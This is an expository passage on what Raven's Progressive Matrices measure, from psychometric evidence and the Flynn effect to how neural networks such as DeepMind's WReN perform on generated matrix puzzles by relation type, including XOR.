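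With ability tests, the correlations between scores serve as the similarities. Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and jigsaw-like assembly correlate at 0.3 with one another, and a matrix test correlates at 0.6 with each of them. The program can put the first three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the matrix test in the middle. If the sides are 1 unit long, the matrix test is 0.58 units from each corner, so the stronger correlations match the shorter distances.

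Maps of real tests look similar. Marshalek, Lohman and Snow (1983), in *The complexity continuum in the radex and hierarchical models of intelligence*, found that tests nearer the centre correlate more strongly with the general factor, g. One of their maps, which Carpenter and colleagues reproduce, uses the scores of 241 high school students. Raven's test is near the centre, close to a test in which people complete series of letters. Simpler tests are further out, in separate verbal, numerical and spatial clusters.

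In 1984 Snow, Kyllonen and Marshalek summarised several such maps in an idealised one, with Raven's test at the exact centre. Number series, verbal analogies and geometric analogies surround it, and tests with sums, word beginnings and incomplete pictures are near the edge. The central tests correlate strongly despite their different content, which suggests that people solve them with the same kind of reasoning. Marshalek and colleagues proposed that complex tests require more planning and checking, much as BETTERAVEN's goal monitor does.

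But complexity cannot be the whole explanation. In another chapter of the volume by Ronning and colleagues, Arthur Jensen describes how university students judged simple statements about the order of three letters, such as "A before B". Each judgment took about a second. Faster students scored higher on Raven's Advanced form. The correlation was about 0.50, as high as the correlation for a difficult test of verbal knowledge and reasoning. Negative statements, such as "A not before B", took 0.21 seconds longer on average, but speed on them correlated no more strongly with Raven scores (0.39, against 0.42 for positive statements). Jensen called this result puzzling and planned to repeat the study.

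### How much of the score is g?

A test can be at the centre of the map without being a pure measure of g, because maps of this kind use only the order of the correlations. In the invented example, the map would look the same if the matrix test correlated at 0.4 with the others instead of 0.6, although it would then have much less in common with them.

In *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015), the psychologist Gilles Gignac used three large samples to estimate the sources of variation in Raven scores. About 50% of the variation was shared with g, and another 10% was shared only with other tests of fluid intelligence. About 25% was reliable but specific to Raven's test, which leaves roughly 15% for measurement error.

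A test that shares half its variation with g correlates with it at about 0.71. That is high, but Gignac did not consider it remarkable for an intelligence test, and he advised researchers not to use Raven's test alone to estimate g. The specific 25% matters for comparing relations because it could include practice with grids of figures or skill with particular rules, and the estimate does not separate these.

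A large general factor need not come from a single mental process. Jensen illustrates this with an imaginary analogies test about the names of his relatives. If his family and other families took it, his family would do well on nearly every item and the others would do badly. The items would correlate strongly and produce a large general factor, but that factor would reflect knowledge of his family.

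### One scale of difficulty

There is also evidence from the items themselves. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In the model, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The model also assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for everyone, so if item 20 is harder than item 10 for one person, it can't be easier for another.

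Raven's test was one of the first that Rasch found to fit his model. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, cite several later studies in which the test also fitted fairly well, and they found the same in their own data. This supports adding up the item scores.

However, the model uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. One person may fail an item by matching the wrong figures and another by forgetting a rule they had already found, but both get zero. Fox and Mitchum point out that two groups can solve the items in different ways and still produce scores that fit the model.

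### Two groups of relations

In *What do Raven's Matrices measure?* (2005), Mackintosh and Bennett compared male and female test-takers on items with different rules. They attributed performance on the early items to a perceptual factor, which fits Hunt's observation that people can solve these items by continuing a pattern. The analytic items fell into two partly separate groups, divided by the rule types in Carpenter and colleagues' catalogue.

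| Rules in the group | Closest later relations | Panels, by Barrett and colleagues' division | Sex difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition or subtraction; distribution of two | OR; XOR | 2 | males scored higher |
| Progression; distribution of three | progression; consistent union | 1 and 3 | no clear difference |

If all these items measured one ability equally well, an advantage on one group of items should also appear on the other. The finding therefore suggests that the first group draws on some additional skill. But Fox and Mitchum describe the male advantage on Raven's test as minor, and note that it was not robust in a 2008 analysis by Vigneau and Bors. A small difference that doesn't appear consistently across samples is weak evidence for dividing the test in two.

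If the grouping is right, it does not fit the panel count well, because progression and consistent union are at opposite ends of that count yet belong together, while the relations in the middle form a separate group. Halford and colleagues' method of splitting relations into pairs fits better because it separates progression and consistent union from XOR and, less sharply, from OR. The grouping may also arise because addition and XOR require people to superimpose figures in their heads, which is a spatial skill.

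An average order of difficulty may hide differences between people. A study could find that XOR is harder than consistent union overall, but much harder for one group of test-takers and only slightly harder for another.

### Rising scores on a test without words

Differences between generations raise the same problem. Test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, the average rise was two to four IQ points per decade, and about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence as on tests of crystallized intelligence. Some of the largest gains were on Raven's test. This surprised psychologists, because they had thought culture hardly affected scores on a test of abstract figures.

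Results from other tests make it doubtful that g rose enormously within two generations, as the gains on Raven's test would imply if that test were a pure measure of g. *To g or Not to g?* examines 1,187 American children who took versions of a Wechsler intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. The gains on the Wechsler test differed widely between subtests and were not strictly proportional to how strongly each subtest measures g.

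Biological explanations also have problems. Better nutrition can raise scores, but Fox and Mitchum note that the effects are fairly small and that improvements in diet do not correspond well to when and where scores rose. Genetic change cannot explain why younger brothers outscored older ones in a Norwegian study of 69,000 pairs. Fox and Mitchum propose instead that people born more recently have learned a more flexible way of looking for analogies.

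### Matching figures that look different

Their idea is easiest to see with letters. The answer to "K M is to P R as K M is to P what?" is R, which a person can find by copying. The answer to "K M P is to P K M as T K T is to M M what?" is K, because every letter in each half of the analogy occurs twice. Nothing about the letter K itself suggests that it should be one of a pair, so the solver has to stop thinking about particular letters and look for a role that any of them could fill.

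The second analogy uses the distribution-of-two rule, the least familiar in the 1990 catalogue. Fox and Mitchum remark that the rule is no stranger than sorting socks. It is hard because people cannot see it directly in the figures.

They define three levels of dissimilarity, according to what the figures that a solver has to match have in common.

| Level | What matching figures share | Example |
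|---|---|---|
| 1 | appearance and position | the number of dots rises from left to right in every row |
| 2 | appearance or position | in every row, the middle panel combines the two outer ones |
| 3 | only their role in the rule | every element appears in two panels of its row, in varying positions |

The level depends on the drawing as well as the relation. A consistent union is at Level 1 if each row has one, two and three dots in the same order, and at Level 2 if the order changes from row to row. It can reach Level 3 if the shapes change too, so that the solver has to recognise a wide triangle and a narrow, folded one as the same kind of thing. The relation joins three panels in all these cases, so counting panels does not distinguish them.

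Fox and Mitchum gave each rule in Set II the lowest level at which a solver could match the figures, working by either rows or columns, and then averaged the levels for each item. In the first section's sample puzzle, the shapes and textures keep their appearance but change position, so they are at Level 2, while the directions are at Level 1. The average of the three levels is 1.67, the same as for item 1 of Set II.

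Item 34 contains the same kinds of rule but averages 2.25. Its less similar figures and extra rule may explain why far more students fail it.

### Which items became easier

Fox and Mitchum predicted that people born later would do better mainly on items with dissimilar figures. To test this, they compared results from Forbes's 2,256 test-takers, most of them born around 1940, with results from 1,611 students born around 1990, drawn from five later studies. Both groups were about 20 years old when they took the test.

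The average item had a pass rate of 60% in the earlier group and 63% in the later one. Because these averages are similar, the comparison can focus on which items changed. But the study reveals little about the size of the Flynn effect, since Forbes's group scored unusually well for its time.

Items with more rules also tend to have less similar figures, so the table gives correlations for each feature with the other held constant.

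| | Dissimilarity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, born about 1940 | −0.61 | −0.59 |
| Pass rate, born about 1990 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| Change in pass rate between the groups | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Both features made items harder for both generations, but only dissimilarity predicted which items the later group had gained on. The correlation of 0.60 means that dissimilarity accounts for 36% of the variation in gains not explained by the number of rules. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 36 items, and the plausible range is 0.34 to 0.78. The result was in the same direction when Fox and Mitchum separately compared each of the five later samples with Forbes's group.

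Besides being born earlier, the first group was British and mostly male, and included many air force recruits. The later group was mostly female and consisted of university students in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa. The difference in sex ratio is unlikely to have produced the result. If males do have an advantage on items that use addition and distribution of two, which are at Levels 2 and 3, the larger share of women would have reduced the later group's gains on those items. Differences in education are harder to rule out as a cause.

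The levels also depend on an assumption about what people see. Fox and Mitchum treated triangles of different widths as dissimilar, although anyone who has learned geometry at school may recognise them all as triangles. The researchers accept that an item's level could differ between populations.

### Equal scores with different errors

In a second study, Fox and Mitchum asked whether the same score means the same thing for both generations. They analysed the answers of 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 people with an average age of 19, who all took the same 32 items between 2008 and 2010. The older group averaged 10.8 correct answers and the younger group 17.1.

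Wrong answers also earned credit for each rule they satisfied. In the sample puzzle, someone who chose the square with a dark horizontal line would score zero on the ordinary count but get credit for the shape and texture rules. By this measure, older people had found more rules than younger people with the same ordinary score. The effect was modest, with a correlation of 0.23. Of the 18 items that showed a clear difference between the generations, 11 fitted this pattern and seven showed the opposite.

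Fox and Mitchum conclude that the older generation lost more points to figures it could not match, and was limited less by having to keep track of rules. A direct test of this idea did not support it, because the two generations did not differ in the predicted way when credit depended on the level of dissimilarity. Fox and Mitchum attribute this result to the matrix test's wrong answer options, few of which distinguish between the levels.

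Caution is also needed because a person can choose a nearly correct option for its resemblance to the rest, without having found any rule. This study also doesn't separate the effects of age and generation, although Fox and Mitchum cite Merrill Hiscock's estimate that ageing causes only about a third of the gap in Raven scores between old and young people.

Fox and Mitchum also interpret the two 1990 programs differently. They stress that FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN differ only in their stored instructions, which they consider a kind of knowledge rather than a difference in working memory. People may likewise have learned to try another match when pairing figures with the same name fails.

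Scores have since stopped rising in some places. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German students' scores on another test of reasoning with figures fell by about five IQ points in ten years. The items worked the same way in all the years compared, so a change in the test is an unlikely cause. In Austria, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests, and therefore the general factor, weakened.

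### Time limits and short forms

The number of items people reach also affects what the total score measures. The optional time limit for Set II is 40 minutes, but some researchers allow only 20. In one of the five later samples, 522 students had 20 minutes, and only 30 completed all 36 items.

The items people miss when time runs out differ systematically from the earlier ones, as averages calculated from Fox and Mitchum's list of items show.

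| Items in Set II | Average number of rules | Average level of dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 13–24 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 25–36 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

A strict time limit therefore gives more weight to simple items with similar figures, and it makes some of the later items a measure of speed. Of the five samples, only the 20-minute one showed clearly smaller gains since Forbes's time on items with more rules (a correlation of −0.38). These items tend to come late, so lack of time is a likely reason. The main result for dissimilarity held in this sample too, and Fox and Mitchum got similar results from the 42 students who had completed at least 34 items.

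Babcock's 2002 study of errors found that older and younger adults made similar kinds of mistakes. Fox and Mitchum point out that her participants also had only 20 minutes, so many may have guessed on the harder items or left them blank. Guessing could hide a real difference between the age groups.

Short forms avoid the time pressure but can change the mix of relations. The first 12 items of Set II would make a test with few rules per item and mostly similar figures. Taking every third item gives an average of 2.4 rules per item and a dissimilarity of 1.98, close to the full set's 2.5 and 1.96. Matching these averages doesn't guarantee the same balance of relations, because a 12-item test might have only one or two items with a distribution of two.

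## DeepMind's generated matrices and the relations a trained network found hard

Raven's items differ in so many ways at once that their error rates don't show how hard any single relation is. XOR, for example, never occurs alone in them. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind used a program to generate thousands of puzzles for each relation on its own. They tested neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. XOR was the hardest relation for the best network. Its results for the other relations give little support to the panel count and depend heavily on which attributes each relation applied to.

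### From triples to pictures

DeepMind's collection has the name Procedurally Generated Matrices. Each puzzle begins as a list of one to four triples, and each triple combines a relation, a type of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shade of the shapes rises along the rows or columns. The program turns such a list into a puzzle in four steps:

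1. It draws the triples at random from the 29 permitted combinations. One puzzle cannot have relations on both the number and the position of shapes, because the two attributes constrain each other.
2. It picks random values that obey each relation. Shade and size have ten possible values each, the number of shapes runs from zero to nine, and there are seven types of shape.
3. It fills in the remaining attributes. These either keep one value across the whole matrix or vary at random as distracting attributes. In the random case, the program avoids values that would create another relation by accident.
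4. It draws the panels.

The networks trained on 1.2 million puzzles and were tested on another 200,000. In most of the puzzles, only one relation matters. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022), a survey of networks that solve such puzzles, gives the average as 1.37 relations per puzzle.

### Scoring an answer by comparing panels in pairs

Barrett and colleagues first tried standard image-processing networks, then designed their own, the Wild Relation Network (WReN). They named it after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the original test.

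WReN puts one answer option in the blank, which gives it nine panels. An image-processing network turns each panel into a list of numbers and adds a label for its place in the grid. A second network, g, then takes the panels two at a time. WReN adds up the results for all the pairs, and a third network, f, turns the total into a score for that option:

s = f( Σ g(y, z) )

Here y and z stand for any two of the nine panels. WReN repeats the process for each of the eight options and chooses the one with the highest score.

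WReN compares panels only in pairs, but the total contains enough information to check a relation among three. If a vertical line appears in two panels of a row, one pair of panels shares it, and if it appears in all three, three pairs do. The function f could use such counts to tell a valid XOR row from an invalid one, if it kept the counts for different lines and rows separate.

| Network | Correct answers |
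|---|---|
| Context-blind ResNet-50 (answer options only) | 22.4% |
| Simple image network | 33.0% |
| LSTM, which reads the panels in sequence | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50, a much deeper image network | 42.0% |
| Wild-ResNet, which scores each option separately | 48.0% |
| WReN | 62.6% |

Guessing gives 12.5%, so the answer options alone contain some clues. Wild-ResNet's result suggests that scoring the options separately helped somewhat, but WReN did almost 15 percentage points better. The most obvious reason is that WReN compares pairs of panels.

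### Accuracy by relation

The next table covers puzzles with a single relation. The baseline in brackets is the accuracy of the context-blind network on the same kind of puzzle. The last column gives WReN's gain over the baseline as a share of the largest possible gain, which is (accuracy − baseline) / (100 − baseline).

| Relation | Panels | WReN (blind baseline) | Difference | Share of the rest solved |
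|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 | 64.7% (30.1%) | 34.6 | 49.5% |
| AND | 2 | 63.2% (17.2%) | 46.0 | 55.6% |
| Consistent union | 3 | 60.1% (28.0%) | 32.1 | 44.6% |
| Progression | 1 | 55.4% (15.7%) | 39.7 | 47.1% |
| XOR | 2 | 53.2% (20.2%) | 33.0 | 41.4% |

Average accuracy is 55.4% for progression, the only unary relation, 60.4% for the three binary relations and 60.1% for the ternary one. If relations between fewer panels were easier, progression would be the easiest, but it has the lowest average. After subtracting the baseline, the averages become 39.7, 37.9 and 32.1 points, so progression ranks first and the averages fall as the number of panels rises.

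The subtraction is too rough to support the panel count because the baseline is a network that works differently from WReN. The baseline receives all eight options together, so it can learn to pick the one that shares the most features with the others. WReN scores each option without information about the other seven. *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (2020), which presents a later network, notes that models of this kind cannot compare the options with one another. WReN may still have learned that some panels are more likely to be answers than others. For instance, correct panels in OR puzzles tend to contain many elements. But nobody knows how many of WReN's answers came from such clues.

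The calculation in the last column is as reasonable as subtraction, and it gives a third ranking: 48.8% for the binary relations, 47.1% for progression and 44.6% for consistent union. On every measure, the three averages are closer together than the figures for AND and XOR, which both combine two panels.

### What the relations applied to

The attribute made far more difference than the relation.

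| Attribute or object | WReN (blind baseline) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80.1% (18.1%) | 62.0 |
| Position | 77.3% (27.5%) | 49.8 |
| Type | 61.0% (28.1%) | 32.9 |
| Colour | 58.9% (18.7%) | 40.2 |
| Size | 26.4% (16.3%) | 10.1 |
| Lines | 78.3% (27.5%) | 50.8 |
| Shapes | 46.2% (18.6%) | 27.6 |

WReN's accuracy differs by 54 points between number and size puzzles, but by less than 12 between OR and XOR puzzles. Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN had trouble telling similar sizes apart, which is plausible with ten sizes in panels only 80 pixels wide. The network may therefore fail a size puzzle by misreading the sizes, before it has to work out the relation.

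*Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* offers further evidence that perception matters. Its network, MRNet, processes every panel at three levels of detail. On puzzles with one relation, the coarse level did best with lines, the middle level with the number of shapes, and the fine level with most other attributes of shapes.

This affects the comparison of relations because they do not all apply to the same attributes equally often. Progression, for example, never applies to line types.

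*Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020) reports results for nine later networks on the same test, both overall and by category, which makes it possible to estimate the effect. The figures fit a generator that chooses shapes or lines with equal probability, then one of that object's attributes, then one of the relations permitted for that attribute. This assumption reproduces every network's overall accuracy on single-relation puzzles to within 0.05 points. It implies that lines make up about 31% of the progression puzzles, 51% of the consistent unions and 55% of the OR, AND and XOR puzzles.

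Suppose that WReN was equally good at every relation and that only the difference between lines and shapes mattered. Its expected scores would then be:

| Relation | Expected from the share of lines | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Consistent union | 62.4% | 60.1% |
| OR | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| AND | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| XOR | 63.8% | 53.2% |

Scores on four of the five relations are within about two points of the expected score, and only XOR is much harder than expected. The apparent difficulty of progression could therefore come entirely from its smaller share of line puzzles.

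Adjusting for the five attributes instead of the two objects gives expected scores between 59.6% and 61.7% for every relation. Progression and XOR both fall about six points below their expected scores. XOR is unusually hard under either adjustment. Accuracy for every combination of relation, object and attribute would show which adjustment is better.

The 2018 figures are also inconsistent. Barrett and colleagues report 68.5% accuracy across all single-relation puzzles, but accuracy is below 65% on each of the five relations, and an average cannot be higher than all its parts. An equal mix of line and shape puzzles would give about 62%. The breakdown by relation may come from a different training run, so it is safer to compare the relations with one another than with the overall figure.

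### Is XOR hard because no straight line separates it?

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of artificial neurons cannot compute XOR. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a short proof.

Take one element, such as a vertical line. Let x₁ be 1 if the first panel contains it and 0 if not, and define x₂ in the same way for the second panel. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers yes if the result is positive. With both weights set to 1, a constant of −0.5 gives OR and a constant of −1.5 gives AND. XOR would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

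- b < 0, because an element in neither panel stays out
- w₁ + b > 0, because an element in the first panel only goes in
- w₂ + b > 0, because an element in the second panel only goes in
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, because an element in both panels stays out

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too, which contradicts the last condition. XOR is therefore not linearly separable, meaning that on a graph with x₁ and x₂ as axes, no straight line can separate the two cases in which the element goes in from the two in which it stays out.

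The limit applies only to a single layer. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) notes that even a small network with several layers can solve the problem. One neuron can compute OR, another AND, and a third can subtract the AND result from the OR result. WReN has many layers, so it could compute XOR, although a function that needs an intermediate step could still take longer to learn.

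This explanation has a more basic problem. WReN receives a completed row and judges whether it is valid, rather than working out the third panel from the first two, so the relevant function has three inputs. With three inputs, OR is not linearly separable either. A row without the element is valid, so b > 0. A row with the element only in the first panel is invalid, so w₁ + b < 0, and likewise w₃ + b < 0 for the third panel. But a row with the element in both of these panels is valid, which requires w₁ + w₃ + b > 0. That is impossible, because w₁ and w₃ are each below −b, which is negative, so their sum is also below −b. A similar argument shows that AND is not linearly separable.

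Linear separability therefore distinguishes XOR from AND and OR only for a network that computes the missing panel. It cannot by itself explain why WReN, which judges completed rows, did ten points worse on XOR than on AND. A better candidate is that WReN depends on comparing panels two at a time, and such comparisons can reveal some violations of OR and AND but none of XOR, as described earlier.

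### What later networks do with each relation

Jahrens and Martinetz tested something close to this idea. Their network compares panels in several rounds. After each round, it builds a new description of every panel that includes how the panel relates to the others, and the next round compares these new descriptions. Comparing two descriptions can then involve three or more panels.

Jahrens and Martinetz also replaced WReN's dropout with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not fit chance patterns in the data.

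| Relation | WReN, 2018 | L2, one round | L2, three rounds | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 64.7% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 98.7% |
| AND | 63.2% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Consistent union | 60.1% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| Progression | 55.4% | 87.9% | 87.0% | 99.7% |
| XOR | 53.2% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| All puzzles | 62.6% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 98.0% |

Changing the regularisation halved the errors without giving the network any new way to compare panels, so much of WReN's weakness came from its training. Progression moved from fourth place to second, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 2018 order.

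Two more rounds of comparison then raised accuracy on XOR by almost nine points and changed accuracy on every other relation by less than one. Jahrens and Martinetz conclude that extra rounds help networks learn more complex relations. However, these versions solved only 72% of the puzzles about colour, which may have hidden gains on the other relations. In versions that handled colour well, using three rounds instead of one removed between 64% and 83% of the errors on every relation, including 72% on XOR, so the extra rounds clearly help with XOR but may help with the other relations about as much.

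For their best version, Jahrens and Martinetz represented each pixel's brightness as 20 numbers instead of one and changed the procedure for adjusting the weights. The new representation made training less predictable. In about half of the runs, the network did not solve the colour problem, so a single run can be misleading about what a network can learn.

XOR had the lowest accuracy in eight of their nine versions. Consistent union was easier than OR, AND and XOR in all nine, although it joins three panels and they join two. In the best version, consistent union and progression had error rates of about 0.3%, compared with 1.3% for OR, 2.5% for AND and 6.1% for XOR. Halford and colleagues' method of splitting relations into pairs gives the same grouping for solvers who already know the possible steps and sets. A network trained on over a million puzzles may well know them. But the relations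 apply to different attributes, so part of the gap may be due to the attributes rather than the relations.

### More relations and more distraction

WReN's accuracy fell as puzzles gained relations, but not all the way.

| Relations in the puzzle | WReN | Context-blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 23.5% |

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a fourth relation makes a puzzle more complex but also provides more evidence for the right answer. A solver who finds two relations may already be able to discard most of the options, and a puzzle with four relations offers more chances to find two.

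The dip at three relations appears in another network too. In *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hahne, Lüddecke and colleagues (2019) combined WReN with the Transformer, a type of network developed for language. Their network solved 88.2% of all puzzles, doing worst on those with three relations (82.7%) and best on those with four (90.5%). People taking Raven's test generally make more errors as the number of rules rises, but few Raven's items have four rules, and their wrong options are designed differently from those in DeepMind's puzzles.

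Distracting attributes had a larger effect than the choice of relation. WReN solved 62.6% of the puzzles with them and 78.3% without them, a difference that neither the number of panels nor the number of variables reflects. As with Raven's harder items, solving these puzzles partly involves deciding which changes to ignore.

### Training the network to name the relations

Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to predict why an answer was right by marking which of 12 objects, attributes and relations mattered in each puzzle. For a progression of shape sizes, the network had to mark "shape", "size" and "progression". If the puzzle also had an XOR on line types, the network had to add "line", "type" and "XOR", but the marks did not show which relation belonged to which attribute.

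Even this incomplete explanation raised WReN's accuracy from 62.6% to 76.9%. It lowered the context-blind network's accuracy from 22.4% to 13.5%, barely above guessing. WReN's gain is therefore unlikely to come from better use of clues in the answer options.

WReN chose the right answer in 87.4% of the puzzles where all its marks were correct, and in 34.8% of the others. The gap was widest for relations, with accuracy of 86.8% when the network named them correctly and 32.1% when it did not. For attributes, the figures were 79.5% and 49.0%. This does not prove that WReN reached its answers by identifying the relation, because an easy puzzle makes both the relation and the answer easier to find.

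Hahne and colleagues' network detected XOR about as often as other relations. It found XOR in 91.2% of the puzzles that contained it, compared with 90.5% for progression, 91.8% for consistent union, and 94.0% each for OR and AND. Most of the networks' extra trouble with XOR may therefore come after they have recognised it, when they check whether each element follows the rule. The comparison is indirect, since Hahne and colleagues do not report how often their network correctly answered puzzles with each relation.

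That network failed to learn at all without explanations. MRNet scored 93.4% without them and 92.6% with them.

### Familiar relations in new places

All the results so far come from test puzzles of the same kinds as the training puzzles. To find out whether a network has learned XOR as a general idea, researchers have to test it on something it has not practised. Barrett and colleagues explain that people can learn an idea like progression from everyday life, for example by watching plants grow, and apply it to matrix puzzles. Networks have no such experience, so the researchers controlled what the networks saw in training and kept some kinds of puzzle only for the test.

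They built seven held-out tests, each with its own training set:

- **Interpolation:** the networks train on every second shade and size, and the test uses the values in between.
- **Extrapolation:** training uses the lower half of the range of shades and sizes, and the test uses the upper half.
- **Attribute pairs:** four of the 20 possible pairs of attributes never follow relations in the same training puzzle.
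- **Pairs of triples:** 40 of 400 possible pairs of triples never occur together in training.
- **Triples:** seven of the 29 triples never occur in training. A network might practise progressions on other attributes but never on the size of shapes.
- **Line type:** no relation applies to the type of line in training.
- **Shape colour:** no relation applies to the shade of shapes in training.

The table gives WReN's accuracy with and without training on explanations, and the highest result for any network reported in the 2022 survey or in *DIO* (Yuan and Song, 2025).

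| Test | WReN | WReN with explanations | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (nothing held out) | 62.6% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 67.4% | 93.2% |
| Pairs of triples | 41.9% | 56.3% | 98.3% |
| Attribute pairs | 27.2% | 51.7% | 98.3% |
| Triples | 19.0% | 20.1% | 30.8% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 15.5% | 24.9% |
| Line type | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.1% |
| Shape colour | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.9% |

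The tests differ in difficulty, so a lower score does not always mean poorer transfer. Barrett and colleagues compared each score with the network's accuracy on new puzzles that resembled its training puzzles. When trained without explanations, WReN lost 14.6 points on interpolation, about 20 on the two tests with new pairs, and between 44 and 52 on the remaining four.

Later networks have almost solved the tests that recombine familiar triples. Yuan and Song's network, DIO, scored 45.5% on new pairs of triples and 29.9% on new attribute pairs when trained only on the answers. They then used explanations more directly, training the network's internal description of each pattern to match a reference description of the relation involved, and both scores rose to 98.3%. The same change raised the score on new triples only slightly, from 23.3% to 28.8%, and lowered the extrapolation score from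 18.8% to 13.8%.

A network that can combine XOR on line types with a progression on size may thus still fail when XOR applies to an attribute it has never practised. It seems to have learned several narrower skills, such as XOR on line types and XOR on positions, but not a general idea of XOR. If so, its accuracy on XOR is an average over those skills, and the number of panels in the general definition of XOR may have little effect on how well it does at any of them.

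The network may also have failed on shape colour because it had learned to ignore that attribute, which the test required. Shades could still vary at random in the training puzzles, but they never affected the answer.

High scores on the neutral test are weak evidence of these abilities. Jahrens and Martinetz's best network scored 98.0% there but only 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation, both below WReN. Of the 32 methods in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey, only nine had results for all eight tests, and 15 had results for the neutral one alone. One reason is the computation required, since each test has its own 1.42 million puzzles. The later RAVEN collection has 70,000 in total, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, say researchers moved to it because it is smaller.

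### Why there is no human score to compare

Barrett and colleagues declined to give a human baseline. People usually take a matrix test with no practice, while the networks had trained on more than a million puzzles built from the same few relations. Reporting a single score for each would suggest that people and networks had done the same task.

DeepMind's researchers tried some puzzles informally on people. People with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions. The 18 sample puzzles the researchers published are easier to read than the real ones because they use four clearly different shades and sizes instead of ten.

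The DeepMind researchers expected people to do better than networks at carrying a relation over to a new attribute. They argued that someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They did not test this, and without human results for each relation, nobody can tell whether the relations that were hard for the network would also be hard for people on these puzzles. One reason to doubt it is that people taking the HeiQ test found AND almost as hard as XOR and much harder than addition, whereas WReN did nearly as well on AND as on OR.

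## The RAVEN puzzles: shortcuts in the answers and rules left out of training

*RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) presented a smaller set of 70,000 generated matrices, with rules closer to the 1990 catalogue, and reported scores from college students tested on a sample. The set was seriously flawed because some networks could find the right answer from the options alone. Sheng Hu and colleagues repaired the options, and researchers have since used the puzzles to test whether a network can apply a rule left out of its training, or apply a rule it was trained on to a new attribute.

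### Seven layouts and four rules

A RAVEN panel has one or two parts, and each part contains either a single figure or a grid of figures. The students' accuracy varied somewhat between the seven layouts.

| Layout | Contents of a panel | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Center | one figure | 95.5% |
| 2×2 grid | up to four figures | 81.8% |
| 3×3 grid | up to nine figures | 79.6% |
| Left-right | two figures side by side | 86.4% |
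| Up-down | one figure above another | 81.8% |
| Out-in center | one figure inside another | 86.4% |
| Out-in grid | a 2×2 grid inside a figure | 81.8% |
| All | | 84.4% |

Zhang and colleagues used only puzzles whose figures were easy to make out, so 84.4% may be too high for the whole set. The differences between layouts are also uncertain, because every layout's score matches a multiple of 1/44 after rounding, which suggests that each rests on few answers. The researchers compare the lower score on up-down puzzles with the trouble people have recognising upside-down faces, but if each layout had 44 answers, the up-down and left-right scores differ by only two answers. They report no scores for individual rules, so it is unclear which relations the students found hard.

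Five attributes can follow rules: the number, position, type (shape), size and colour (shade) of the figures. The rules apply only along rows. As in DeepMind's puzzles, number and position never follow separate rules in the same part of a panel.

| RAVEN rule | Example row | Earlier name | Panels, by Barrett and colleagues' division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | square, square, square | constant in a row | not classified |
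| Progression | one, three, five figures | progression | 1 |
| Arithmetic | one, three, four figures | figure addition or subtraction | 2 |
| Distribute three | triangle, square, pentagon | consistent union | 3 |

A progression goes up or down in steps of one or two. In arithmetic, the third value is the sum of the first two or the difference between them. For example, suppose the first row has one, two and three figures, the second has one, three and four, and the third starts with one and two. The missing panel then has three figures.

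Position needs its own version of arithmetic because adding numbers is different from combining sets with OR. In I-RAVEN-Mesh, a later dataset with a pattern of lines drawn over each panel, Małkiński and Mańdziuk define arithmetic on position as either the union of two sets of lines, which is OR, or the difference between them, which is figure subtraction.

RAVEN has no separate rule for XOR or AND. Zhang and colleagues merged distribution of two, the catalogue's version of XOR, into distribute three, reasoning that one of the three values can be "nothing". This works for a row with a circle, a cross and nothing, but not for a row where the same element appears in two panels and is missing from the third, because circle, circle and nothing are only two different values. RAVEN scores are therefore little evidence of how well a model handles XOR, the relation DeepMind's network had the most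 trouble with.

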